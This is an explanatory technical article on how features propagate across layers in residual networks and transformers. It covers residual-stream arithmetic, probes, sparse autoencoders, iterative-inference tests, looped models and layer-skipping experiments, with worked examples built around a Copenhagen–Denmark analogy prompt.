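# Feature propagation across layers in residual networks

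## What does it mean for a residual network to carry a concept forward?

A residual network is a deep neural network in which each layer adds its output to the vector it received instead of replacing that vector. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are residual networks. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position, which researchers call the residual stream. Because layers only add to the stream, a property of the text that an early layer detects can remain there, still readable to an outside observer, dozens of layers later.

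Researchers who study feature propagation examine what happens to a feature as it passes through a network's layers. For example, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" as a test case, an analogy whose correct continuation is "Denmark". The network has to identify the city early on and favour the country in its output. The city's representation persists through the layers in between, but researchers disagree about how much those layers change it.

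### The running sum

A transformer layer has two sublayers. Attention moves information between token positions. The multilayer perceptron (MLP), two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them, transforms the vector at each position separately. Each sublayer adds one vector to the stream, its write. With h(l) for the stream that enters layer l, a(l) for the attention write and m(l) for the MLP write,

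h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

Applying this equation repeatedly, back to the bottom of the network, gives

h(L) = h(0) + [a(0) + m(0)] + [a(1) + m(1)] + … + [a(L−1) + m(L−1)]

Here h(0) is the embedding, the vector the network looks up for the token before any layer runs. The stream at any depth is therefore the embedding plus every write so far. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a score for each possible next token.

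*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyzes small transformers in terms of the residual stream, the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier sublayers. It describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Sublayers read from it through a linear projection and add their results back, and that information stays until a later layer deletes it. The paper reports hints that deletion happens, since some MLP neurons have output weights that point nearly opposite to their input weights and so subtract what they detect. In principle, a sublayer can replace the whole stream. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) gives a recipe for an MLP that computes f(h) − h, where h is the current stream, so that adding its output to h leaves only f(h). The skip connection, which carries h forward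 unchanged, therefore preserves information by default but doesn't guarantee that later layers will keep it.

In most current models, each sublayer receives a normalised copy of the stream, and the stream itself is unchanged. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. A common variant skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats normalisation of a fixed input as multiplication by a single number and absorbs the rest into the neighbouring weights.

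That single number makes a sublayer sensitive to a feature's share of the stream. Suppose the Copenhagen component has length 2 in a stream of length 10, a share of 0.2. If later writes on other subjects bring the stream to length 20, the component still has length 2, but its share falls to 0.1. A layer that writes the Copenhagen component again may only be keeping that share from falling.

Writing the residual stream as a sum accounts exactly for the contributions within one run, but it does not predict the contributions in an altered run. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on the transformer architecture, gives the example of adding a vector v at some layer. The stream at later layers does not simply equal the old stream plus v, because every later sublayer receives a different input, passes it through normalisation and a nonlinear function, and produces a different write.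 The architecture alone therefore does not determine how a concept travels through the network, which has to be tested empirically.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as whether a text mentions Copenhagen. Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the stream, given by a vector c of length 1, and that the dot product c·h measures how strongly the feature is present. Experimenters try to find c by training a linear probe on labelled examples. They collect stream vectors from texts with and without the city and fit the direction whose dot product, or score, best separates the two groups. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) tracks this score across layers for four concepts and marks the layer where it rises most steeply. Because the stream is a running sum, the score for any fixed c is exactly c·h(0)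 plus one term for each write, so an experimenter can see which layers contributed to it.

If every feature needed its own dimension, a stream of a few thousand dimensions could hold only a few thousand features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can get around this limit. They trained networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more of them, using directions that were not at right angles.

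Storing more features than dimensions, which is called superposition, causes interference. With five directions spaced evenly around a circle, switching on one feature produces a false reading of 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each of its two neighbours. A nonlinear function can filter out small false readings, and rare features are seldom active together. Spaces with thousands of dimensions also have room for vast numbers of nearly perpendicular directions. Barez and colleagues class superposition as a hypothesis for large language models. They consider the idea that features are directions a useful approximation with known counterexamples, such as features spread over several interacting subspaces.

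Probes require the experimenter to choose the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead proposes candidates by learning a dictionary of directions that rebuild the activations of one layer. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe in *Towards Monosemanticity*, each unit of the dictionary, or latent, has an activation

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·(h − b) + βᵢ)

and the rebuilt vector is

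h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, eᵢ is the direction latent i reads from, dᵢ is the direction it writes to in the reconstruction, and b and βᵢ are learned offsets. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the activations, so only a few latents are active at a time. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to an MLP with 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and studied a 4,096-latent dictionary in detail. The method also works on the residual stream.

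Researchers then inspect the texts on which a latent is most active and attach a label such as "Copenhagen". The label is an interpretation, and the latent is only a candidate for a feature of the network. Each SAE also covers only one layer. A second SAE, trained on the next layer, has its own numbering and may divide the same information differently, so the claim that a feature is the same at both layers is an inference from comparing the two dictionaries.

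### Gradual refinement, separate steps, or both

In the gradual picture, early layers write a rough representation of Copenhagen, and many later layers each adjust it. Some add that the city is a capital, some add that it is Danish, and some move the vector towards a usable answer. "Denmark" emerges gradually over these layers, with no single layer turning the city into the country. This picture fits the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that successive layers refine one estimate instead of building new representations.

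The stepwise picture involves far fewer computations. One identifies the city. Another combines it with the pattern set by Zagreb and Croatia and writes "Denmark", which the output then uses. The answer has to appear at the final colon, after the Copenhagen token, so attention must also copy either the city or the country to that position. The remaining layers contribute nothing to this chain and may process grammar or punctuation while the skip connection carries the city past them.

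*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes a possibility that combines the two, called cross-layer superposition. Because the stream is a sum, two neighbouring layers are almost parallel branches. Both read nearly the same vector and add to the same total, but the upper layer also receives the lower layer's write. If a network has many more layers than a computation has steps, several layers can share one step, each supplying part of the result. Getting from Copenhagen to Denmark would then take a short sequence of real steps, each spread across a handful of layers.

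### What can happen to a feature between layers

In a small example, the stream has four entries: the strength of "Copenhagen", the strength of "Denmark", a trace of the original token embedding, and one unused entry. (Real features do not line up with single entries, but a rotation of the space would align these four.) After an early layer identifies the city, the stream is (2, 0, 1, 0). A later layer then makes one of the following writes.

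| Process | What happens | Later write | Stream afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | The skip connection carries the feature, with no new write of it | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 1, 0) |
| Amplification | A layer reads the feature and writes more of the same feature | (2, 0, 0, 0), a copy of the first entry | (4, 0, 1, 0) |
| Drift | The direction that encodes the same concept changes | (−0.8, 0, 0, 1.6) | (1.2, 0, 1, 1.6) |
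| Recomputation | A layer derives the feature afresh from other information | (2, 0, 0, 0), twice the third entry | (4, 0, 1, 0) |
| Step | A layer produces a different feature, on which a later computation depends | (0, 2, 0, 0), a copy of the first entry into the second | (2, 2, 1, 0) |

Amplification and recomputation produce identical vectors. But if the first entry were zero when the later layer read it, an amplifying layer would write nothing, while a recomputing layer would still write 2. Telling them apart therefore requires intervening on the network rather than only observing it.

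Drift can be mistaken for decay. In the table, the city's component still has length 2 after the write, since 1.2² + 1.6² = 4, but its direction has changed (the cosine between the old and new directions is 0.6). A probe fitted before the write measures only 1.2, so the concept seems to be fading, while a probe fitted afterwards, along (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8), measures the full 2. Pure relay cannot cause this change in direction because it adds nothing.

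A layer's write counts as a step only if later computation uses it. If a layer writes "Denmark" and no later computation reads it, the write is a by-product and the model reached the answer another way. A step can also be spread across layers. For example, one layer might write (0, 1.2, 0, 0) and the next (0, 0.8, 0, 0). If both layers work from the Copenhagen entry, this is cross-layer superposition. If the upper layer instead works from the Denmark entry that the lower one just wrote, it is a step followed by amplification. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity in their own data, where many features strengthen over several layers and either explanation fits.

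In these terms, the gradual picture is mostly amplification and drift, and the stepwise picture is mostly steps joined by relay. Relay has some direct support. *Talking Heads*, a paper on communication between the layers of language models, traces features that earlier layers of GPT-2 write into small subspaces of the residual stream and later layers read.

### What each picture predicts

The persistence of a feature does not favour either picture. Suppose a probe reads 2 for Copenhagen at layer 3 and again at layer 20. In a running sum, this requires only that the writes in between add up to zero along the probe's direction, and the simplest case is that none of them has a component in that direction. Preserving a vector takes no computation, so a feature can persist through layers that don't use it. *What do your logits know? (2026)* gives an example from models that answer questions about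 images. Probes on the hidden states recovered nearly every attribute of the scene with near-perfect accuracy, including the colour and number of background objects, whether or not the question was about them.

Layer removal is more informative. The experimenter deletes both writes of one layer, so that h(l+1) = h(l), and checks whether the answer is still "Denmark". If refinement is gradual, removing any one middle layer should do a little damage, and the damage should grow smoothly as more layers are removed. If there are a few separate steps, most middle layers should be unnecessary for this prompt and one or two should be essential. Where several layers share a step, removing one of them should weaken "Denmark" without eliminating it. Averaging over prompts can hide the difference between gradual refinement and separate steps, because different prompts may have their steps at different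 depths. A few essential layers per prompt, averaged over thousands of prompts, look like modest damage at every layer.

Another approach, used by Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), is to match SAE latents in consecutive layers by the cosine similarity of their directions. If layers refine a feature gradually, similarity should be high between neighbouring layers and fall steadily with distance. If the changes happen in separate steps, there should be long stretches of near-perfect matches, interrupted by new latents with no counterpart in the layer below. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it can't distinguish a feature that every layer doubles from one that no layer changes.

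Attribution estimates how much each active latent contributes to later latents and to the output. If the model refines the concept gradually, attribution should show a long chain of Copenhagen latents, each feeding the next, with Denmark latents developing alongside them. If it works in steps, the path should be short, from the city to the country to the answer. But the path's length also depends on the dictionary. In a hypothetical case from Lindsey and colleagues, two features are present from layer L onwards, the MLPs of layers L+2 and L+3 combine them into a third, and all three last until layer L+4. Describing this takes 13 latents with separate SAEs for each layer, most of them linked only because a feature persists from one layer to the next, and three with an ideal dictionary shared between the layers. Ameisen and colleagues found the same discrepancy on the Copenhagen prompt, where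 one kind of dictionary gave a chain of Copenhagen latents that another kind collapsed.

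## Does each layer push the representation towards a lower error?

The idea that layers refine one estimate comes from research on image classifiers. In 2015, residual networks and the related highway networks, which add learned gates to the skip connections, let researchers train networks with dozens or hundreds of layers. Experimenters found that they could remove almost any single layer from these networks and lose very little accuracy. This result was hard to square with the usual view at the time, that every layer builds a more abstract representation from the one below, from edges to shapes to objects.

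### One estimate, refined in stages

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, argued that neighbouring layers work on the same features. A residual image classifier is divided into stages, and each stage contains blocks of a few layers with a skip connection around them. The vectors keep their size within a stage, and a projection changes it between stages. They argued that the first block of a stage makes a rough estimate of that stage's features, the later blocks improve it, and new features appear only at the next projection.

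Greff and colleagues made this precise by treating each block's output as an unbiased estimate of Aᵢ, the value that feature i is approaching. If aᵢ(k) is the feature's value after block k, then aᵢ(k) − Aᵢ should average zero over many images, so the average write must also be zero. Using 5,000 images and a 50-layer classifier, they found average errors close to zero in the first three of four stages, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. In the fourth stage, the estimates were too low.

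This is weaker evidence than it seems. Nobody knows the true Aᵢ, and if the stage's final output is used instead, a sum of unrelated random writes also passes the test. With four such writes, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the error averages zero throughout, and its standard deviation falls from 1.73 after the first write to 1.41, then 1, then 0.

The paper also reproduces a more direct example from a visualisation study by Chu, Yang and Tadinada, who followed one image filter through the three blocks of a stage. In the first block, the nine image patches that activated the filter most were three light sources and six shiny highlights. In later blocks, eight of the nine were highlights. In this example, the filter keeps responding to the same recognisable feature and becomes more selective, though only over three blocks.

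Greff and colleagues found that refinement didn't suit every task. In a small language model, layers with a gate that could discard parts of their input reached a perplexity of about 79 (lower is better), against 91 for plain residual addition. Transformers also lack the projections that mark the stages of an image classifier, because their residual stream has the same width throughout. The account is therefore compatible with a transformer having one long stage or many short ones.

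### Many paths of different lengths

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, explained the same robustness differently. Two residual blocks f₁ and f₂ turn an input y into

y + f₁(y) + f₂(y + f₁(y))

so information can pass through both blocks, through either one alone, or through neither. That makes four paths, and n blocks make 2ⁿ. Deleting a block closes half of the paths and leaves the other half open. A plain network has only one path, and deleting any layer breaks it.

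They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Deleting any one layer of a plain 15-layer network reduced it to guessing. Deleting one block from a 54-block residual network made no noticeable difference, except at the blocks between stages, where the error rose modestly. Deleting ten random blocks raised the error from about 6% to around 20%, and with twenty gone performance collapsed. Swapping blocks also raised the error smoothly.

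Veit and colleagues concluded that the paths behave like an ensemble of shallow networks that don't depend much on one another. Greff and colleagues objected that this doesn't explain how a block can still work when its input changes. If all the blocks in a stage refine the same features, removing one only gives the next a slightly worse version of its usual input. The deletion results fit both explanations.

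The paths are easiest to separate in the gradient, the signal that tells each weight how to change during training. The derivative of a block is I + J, where I comes from the skip connection and J from the block's own layers. Multiplying out the derivatives of all the blocks gives one term per path. Veit and colleagues sampled these terms and found that they shrink exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. Almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. When they trained the network on a random 23 of its 54 blocks at a time, so that paths of about this length dominated, its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for normal training. The network therefore needs shorter chains of dependent computation than its number of layers suggests. A chain of 5 to 17 blocks could still consist of either refinements or separate steps.

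### A test with the gradient

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave the hypothesis a definition that experimenters could test: each block should move the vector in a direction that lowers the error. Let loss(h) be the penalty for the prediction that vector h leads to, and let g be its gradient, which lists how much the loss rises per unit of increase in each entry of h. For a small write F,

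loss(h + F) ≈ loss(h) + F·g

The terms left out grow with the square of F. Applying the approximation at every block gives

final loss ≈ loss(h(0)) + F(0)·g(0) + F(1)·g(1) + …

Training reduces the final loss, so it favours writes whose dot product with the gradient is negative.

For example, suppose h has two entries, the scores for "Denmark" and "Sweden", and both equal 1. Each answer then has a probability of 0.5. If "Denmark" is correct, the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.693 and the gradient is (−0.5, 0.5). A write of (0.2, 0) has a dot product of −0.1 with the gradient, so the predicted loss is 0.593. The actual loss is 0.598. A write of (0.2, 0.2) raises both scores equally, so its dot product is zero and the loss stays the same. The approximation can be inaccurate for large writes. For a write of (2, 0), it predicts a loss of −0.307, which is impossible because this loss can't be negative, and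 the actual loss is 0.127.

Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine between write and gradient in four residual image classifiers. On average it was negative for every block, and more strongly negative for higher blocks. In the two networks with a single convolution layer outside the blocks, the first block's write was up to twice as long as the vector it was added to, and later writes were much shorter. Removing the first few blocks of these networks severely damaged performance, while removing most later ones had little effect. The contrast was milder in the other two networks, which have extra convolutions between stages. They conclude that early blocks learn new representations and later blocks refine them, and that convolutions between stages, where present, take over much of the early blocks' role. The study that defined iterative inference therefore also found distinct steps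 near the bottom of the network, where the writes are large and the first-order approximation is least accurate.

The top blocks did refine the representation, but only slightly. The researchers applied the last block of a 110-layer classifier 20 more times. The activations exploded until the researchers scaled down the block's output. With scaling, accuracy on borderline test images, those close to changing class, rose from 43% to 53%. There were about 51 such images, so roughly five more were classified correctly. The loss on the whole test set increased.

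If the later blocks all make the same kind of correction, they should be able to share one set of weights. Jastrzębski and colleagues tested this by training the 110-layer network with shared weights from the fifth block of each stage onwards. Activations exploded again, and the network overfitted. It improved when each use of the shared block had its own batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from a batch of images.

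| Network | Weights | Test error, CIFAR-10 | Test error, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 layers, nothing shared | 0.57 million | 6.99% | 29.66% |
| 110 layers, later blocks shared | 0.57 million | 6.62% | 29.94% |
| 110 layers, nothing shared | 1.74 million | 6.13% | 27.54% |

A network that repeated a block did better than a shallower network of the same size on one dataset and worse on the other. The network with separate weights did best on both, so its blocks did something that repetition did not. The repeated block also had separate normalisation for each repetition, so it computed a slightly different function each time.

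### The same test in a language model

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) repeats the gradient experiment on a transformer, Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 32 layers, using about 16 million tokens of text. At every layer, the cosine between write and gradient was negative at least 95% of the time, and its magnitude never exceeded 0.05. The paper's main method, the tuned lens, learns a linear map and an offset for each layer that convert its stream into the final layer's format, then reads off a next-token prediction. These predictions tend to converge smoothly on the model's final prediction.

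A cosine of −0.05 is far from what chance would produce when the vectors have millions of dimensions. Two random directions in d dimensions have an average cosine of zero and a typical deviation of 1/√d. Belrose and colleagues treated the writes for a whole text as one vector, with 4,096 numbers for each of 2,048 tokens, so d is 8,388,608 and the typical deviation is 0.00035. When they compared 250 random vectors with one another, only 5% of the cosines fell below −0.0006. A value of −0.05 is about 145 times the typical deviation.

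A useful write can also have a small cosine with the gradient. In the example with Denmark and Sweden, the write (0.2, 0) has a cosine of −0.71 with the gradient. If the vectors have a third entry that doesn't affect this prediction, and the write is (0.2, 0, 4), the loss falls by the same amount as before, but the cosine is −0.035.

Most of each write remains unexplained, however. At a cosine of 0.05, the part of the write along the gradient accounts for 0.25% of its squared length. The other 99.75% has no first-order effect on the loss for that text. It might carry information that matters only in combination with later writes, that later layers remove, or that is useless for that text.

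The random baseline is also easy to beat, because real writes and gradients occupy far fewer directions than random vectors do. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) shows how much this can matter for a related measurement, the cosine between the writes of two neighbouring layers. A cosine of −0.1 is a six-sigma event against random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, but a typical cosine in the paper's data, near −0.2, is only about three sigma against vectors drawn from the layers' actual outputs. A more realistic baseline would probably shrink the margin in the Pythia result too, though the consistent sign would still need explaining. Each cosine in the Pythia result also pools 2,048 tokens, so it can be negative for almost every text even if the writes at many individual tokens raise the loss.

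### What a falling loss leaves open

A network could score perfectly on the gradient test without working by gradual refinement. In the four-entry stream from the previous section, the first entry represents Copenhagen and the second represents Denmark. One layer writes the city, (2, 0, 0, 0), and a later layer copies the first entry into the second. Suppose the output depends only on the Denmark entry, and raising that entry by 1 lowers the loss by 0.5.

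There are two ways to take the gradient. The derivation above applies the output layer directly to the intermediate vector, which gives (0, −0.5, 0, 0). The city's write then has a dot product of zero, although the answer depends on it. The usual alternative is to compute the gradient backwards through all the later layers. In an image classifier whose stages differ in width, this is the only option for the early stages, because the output layer doesn't fit their vectors. When the gradient includes the later layers, the copying layer makes the Copenhagen entry useful, so the gradient becomes (−0.5, −0.5, 0, 0) and both writes have a dot product of −1. A network that works in two separate steps therefore passes this version of the test at every layer that writes something, as would a network that makes twenty small refinements. Training reinforces any write that helps the prediction, so a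 negative dot product shows little more than that the layers are useful.

The test also measures only the prediction, not how the concept is represented. Once the model has formed the prediction "Denmark", a later layer could amplify the Copenhagen feature, rotate it to a new direction, erase it or leave it unchanged, all with the same effect on the next token. The Pythia result doesn't distinguish these cases.

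Two analyses from September 2026 trace the stream's path more directly and show that it doesn't approach the answer steadily. In *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) compared intermediate states in six language models with their own final states and with final states from other texts. An intermediate state soon became closer to its own final state than to the average alternative, but many individual alternatives remained closer. They also proved that if a point moves straight towards its destination, an alternative that is further away than the destination can never become the closer of the two. In the models, some alternatives did become closer in this way, so the paths must bend.

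Patrawala and colleagues found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other's writes. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the writes of adjacent layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, while those of layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or slightly aligned. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent 5% of the way through training but visible at 21%. Intervening on a layer's write also changed how strongly the next layer corrected it. The researchers suggest that layers write candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones.

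Such reversals can occur while the loss falls. If the gradient is (−1, 0), the writes (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1) each lower the loss by 0.1, and their second components cancel. Measuring the loss after each layer would show two small improvements, but not that the second layer removed most of what the first wrote.

### Networks that really do repeat

Jastrzębski and colleagues noted that a truly iterative procedure applies the same function each time. Looped language models do this by running one block of layers several times, with each pass starting from the result of the last. Experiments on them can show whether repeated refinement is sufficient for a task, but don't settle whether a standard network, with different weights in every layer, works this way.

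Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) make the cleanest comparison in *Closing the Loop*. They trained a looped model with 1.4 billion parameters and a block of 24 layers, and two ordinary models on the same data. The smaller ordinary model has the same 24 layers without the loop. The larger has 72 layers with separate weights, which matches the depth of three passes through the looped block.

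| Benchmark (score) | 24 layers, no loop | Loop, 1 pass | Loop, 2 passes | Loop, 3 passes | Loop, 4 passes | 72 separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, maths problems | 69.1 | 60.7 | 76.5 | 81.6 | 83.3 | 82.8 |
| DROP, reading comprehension | 38.6 | 22.2 | 45.0 | 57.4 | 60.6 | 58.6 |
| HellaSwag, common sense | 57.3 | 51.0 | 56.9 | 58.9 | 59.3 | 67.9 |

With three passes, the looped model came within about a point of the model with 72 separate layers on mathematics and reading, but scored nine points lower on common sense. The looped model had the advantage of about 1.4 times as much training computation. Extra passes soon made little difference. In a trial with eight passes, each of the last four changed the loss by about 0.01 nats or less.

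Saunshi and colleagues (2025) found a similar divide, according to *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026): at equal depth, looped models did about as well as ordinary ones on reasoning tasks but much worse on memorisation. The divide may also explain why estimates of how much looping helps differ so much. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) fits a scaling law to validation loss, which depends on knowledge as well as reasoning. By that measure, a model with 410 million parameters and four passes performs like an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion. In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) used reasoning benchmarks to test models that activate only part of their weights for each token. With the same training compute, their looped model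 matched an ordinary one about twice its size.

Repeating one layer can replace a stack of layers when a task requires no stored facts. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) studied models that predict a column of a table from example rows in the input. A single looped layer performed about as well as a six-layer model, with 20% of the parameters.

Standard language models perform worse when their layers are looped after training. Marchenko and colleagues ran all the layers of the pretrained model Qwen3-1.7B three times in a row and continued training it that way. The second and third passes still had losses about 0.01 and 0.02 nats higher than the first. Mixing the original token embeddings back in before each later pass, in a proportion set by one learned number, reversed the effect. Because the loop included the layers that process raw tokens and those that prepare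 the output, its failure is little evidence about the middle layers. Sun and colleagues (2025), cited by Balef and colleagues, provide more direct evidence. They found that language models still work after some middle layers are removed, but degrade severely when a single layer is repeated. If a layer only moved the representation one more step in a helpful direction, applying it twice should do less damage.

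Distinct steps also appear inside the loop. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) examined four looped models over many passes. In three of them, each layer of the block settled on its own fixed state, so the stream repeated the same cycle on every pass. The layers within a cycle kept different roles, and in most of the models these roles followed an order similar to that in a comparable ordinary model, from bottom to top. The fourth model, Ouro, never settled. On later passes, its early layers moved the stream away from a form that the output layer could read and its later layers moved it back, so the accuracy of the decoded answer fell and then recovered within a single pass. Part of that drop may be a change of format rather than a loss of information, because the researchers decoded every layer with the output matrix, which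 Belrose and colleagues had found unreliable for intermediate layers.

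## How much does each layer change, and what happens when one is removed?

The gradient test shows whether a write helps the prediction, but not how much the write changes the stream or whether any later layer depends on it. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured both in several Llama and Qwen models. Most of their results come from running the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. They chose maths because earlier studies had found it especially sensitive to changes in the layers.

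### The size and direction of a write

Their simplest measure is the length of a layer's write relative to the length of the stream it joins:

relative size = ‖a(l) + m(l)‖ / ‖h(l)‖

This ratio tends to fall with depth even in an untrained network. Normalisation gives every sublayer an input of similar size, so all writes have about the same expected length, while the stream keeps growing. If every layer writes a vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the earlier ones, the stream has length √l after l layers, and the ratio for the next write is 1/√l. That is 0.32 after 10 layers, 0.16 after 40 and 0.11 after 80. Training could offset the decline by enlarging the weights of later layers, but most training penalises large weights.

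Llama 3.1 70B departs from this smooth curve. Its writes keep a steady relative size through the first half, shrink sharply near the middle, especially in attention, and grow again in the last few layers. The 8B and 405B versions show the same drop. In Qwen 3 14B, the later writes stay more stable. Unlike the other models, Qwen 3 32B uses all its layers, and the early ones matter less than the late ones.

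The second measure is the cosine between a write and the stream. Csordás and colleagues interpret a value near zero as adding new content, a positive value as strengthening existing content, and a negative value as erasing it. In the four-entry example from the first section, the stream (2, 0, 1, 0) contains Copenhagen and a trace of the token. Writing more Copenhagen, (2, 0, 0, 0), gives a cosine of 0.89, subtracting some Copenhagen gives −0.89, and writing Denmark, (0, 2, 0, 0), gives zero. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine starts near zero, is mostly positive for a few layers, then stays largely negative until it abruptly turns positive in the middle of the network. On this interpretation, much of the first half of the network erases content already in the stream, while the second half strengthens it.

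The researchers caution that if features are in superposition, their directions overlap, so a write can have a non-zero cosine without strengthening or erasing anything. They also note that when a layer strengthens an old feature while writing a new one, the cosine doesn't reveal the new one. For example, the write (2, 4, 0, 0) has a cosine of 0.4 with the stream and counts as strengthening, although 80% of its squared length is the new Denmark feature. Drift causes a similar error. The write (−0.8, 0, 0, 1.6), which rotated Copenhagen to a new direction without weakening it, has a cosine of −0.4, so some of the apparent erasing in the first half may be re-encoding.

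*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) reports the same switch from negative to positive cosines in Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes. However, *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) reports that writes in the same model family and in OLMo 2 are nearly perpendicular to the stream at every depth. The cosines are therefore small, and their sign describes only a small part of what these layers write.

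### Why similar states don't mean idle layers

In Llama 3.1 70B, the streams at neighbouring layers often have cosines close to 1. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) show in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* that addition alone produces this result, so it is not evidence that most layers do almost nothing. They score the similarity of every pair of layers between 0 and 1, using a measure that ignores rotation and overall scale. Their effective depth is the reciprocal of the average score, including each layer's score with itself. It equals 1 if all L states are identical and L if they are all unrelated.

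If every layer's write is unrelated to the others and has equal variance, and we ignore the embedding, the similarity between the streams after layer l and a later layer m is l/m. The similarity is 0.97 for layers 30 and 31, even though everything layer 31 added was new. Averaging over all pairs gives an effective depth of 2L/(L+1), which is below 2 however deep the network is.

Fifteen of the sixteen language models tested were below even this value, most of them by 20–44%, largely because the writes of different layers are correlated. But random weights give similar results. The trained Llama 3.1 8B has an effective depth of about 1.5 out of 32, and the same architecture with random weights has about 1.1, so an untrained network can have more uniform states than a trained one.

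### Skipping one layer

To find out which layers depend on one another, Csordás and colleagues ran each prompt twice. In the second run they skipped one layer and let the effects spread through the rest of the network. For every later layer they computed

change = ‖w(l) − w′(l)‖ / ‖w(l)‖

where w(l) is the layer's normal write and w′(l) is its write in the altered run. A value of 0 means that the later layer wrote exactly the same vector, and a value of 1 means that the difference was as long as the original write. They kept the maximum over all tokens and prompts, because a layer might need an earlier one only occasionally. That choice makes low values more convincing than high ones, since a single unusual token can produce a high value.

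Skipping a layer in the first half of the network substantially changed what many later layers added to the residual stream. Skipping one in the second half changed later layers' contributions much less, but it changed the output probabilities about as much. The late layers therefore matter for the prediction but mostly don't depend on one another's outputs.

The researchers also skipped layers only up to a random position in the text and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Most layers in the second half now had almost no effect, except for some at the very top. The architecture explains part of this. A write reaches later tokens only if attention in a higher layer reads it, so writes near the top have few ways to reach them, and the last layer's writes have none. But a layer just above the midpoint has nearly 40 attention sublayers above it, so the sharp drop there must come from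 what the model learned.

Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half iteratively refines the prediction. But if each layer corrected the error left by the previous ones, skipping one should change what the next ones write a great deal. Suppose an entry should reach 8 and each layer closes half of the remaining gap. Three layers then write 4, 2 and 1. If the first is skipped, the other two write 4 and 2, twice as much as before, so the measured change is 1. The much smaller changes in Llama suggest that its late layers mostly add separate contributions, each based on information that the first half left in the stream. For a feature such as Copenhagen, this would mean relay through the second half, with several layers reading the same copy rather than each layer amplifying the previous one's output.

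Some correction is still possible, because Patrawala and colleagues found a cosine of about −0.2 between neighbouring writes in Llama 3. If a layer stopped making a correction of that size, its write would change by about 0.2, which is small on this scale.

In another variant, the researchers isolated direct dependence by subtracting one layer's write from a later layer's input without letting the change affect the layers in between. For effects on later tokens, only scattered pairs of layers interacted strongly, and some were far apart. When a layer directly uses a write from a much earlier layer, the skip connections must have carried that write past the layers in between.

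Qwen 3 32B is again an exception. Up to about layer 40 of 64, its layers seem to make little use of one another's results from earlier tokens. After that point all the earlier computations seem to matter, and one layer moves most of the accumulated information to later tokens.

### Reading a prediction before the last layer

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, turns an intermediate stream into a next-token prediction. It applies the model's own final normalisation and output matrix W, as if the remaining layers didn't exist:

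p(l) = softmax(W·Norm(h(l)))

Softmax converts scores into probabilities. The tuned lens from the previous section adds a learned map before this step.

Csordás and colleagues compared these early predictions with the final one by KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical) and by the overlap between the five most likely tokens. In Llama 3.1 70B, the divergence starts to fall and the overlap starts to rise at about the depth where the writes shrink and the cosine turns positive. This is the main support for their claim that the second half of the network works on the prediction.

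The logit lens can miss useful information already in the stream, such as a city that a later layer will use to derive the country. It also misses predictions in a different format. Lombardo and colleagues trained a tuned lens for every layer of their eight models. After the first layer, the tuned lens ranked the model's eventual token first at roughly a fifth to a third of positions, while the logit lens stayed at about 1% throughout the early layers. In the middle layers, the tuned lens reached about 56% and the logit lens 3–10%. The tuned lens improved steadily, whereas the logit lens reached 30–50% only near the top.

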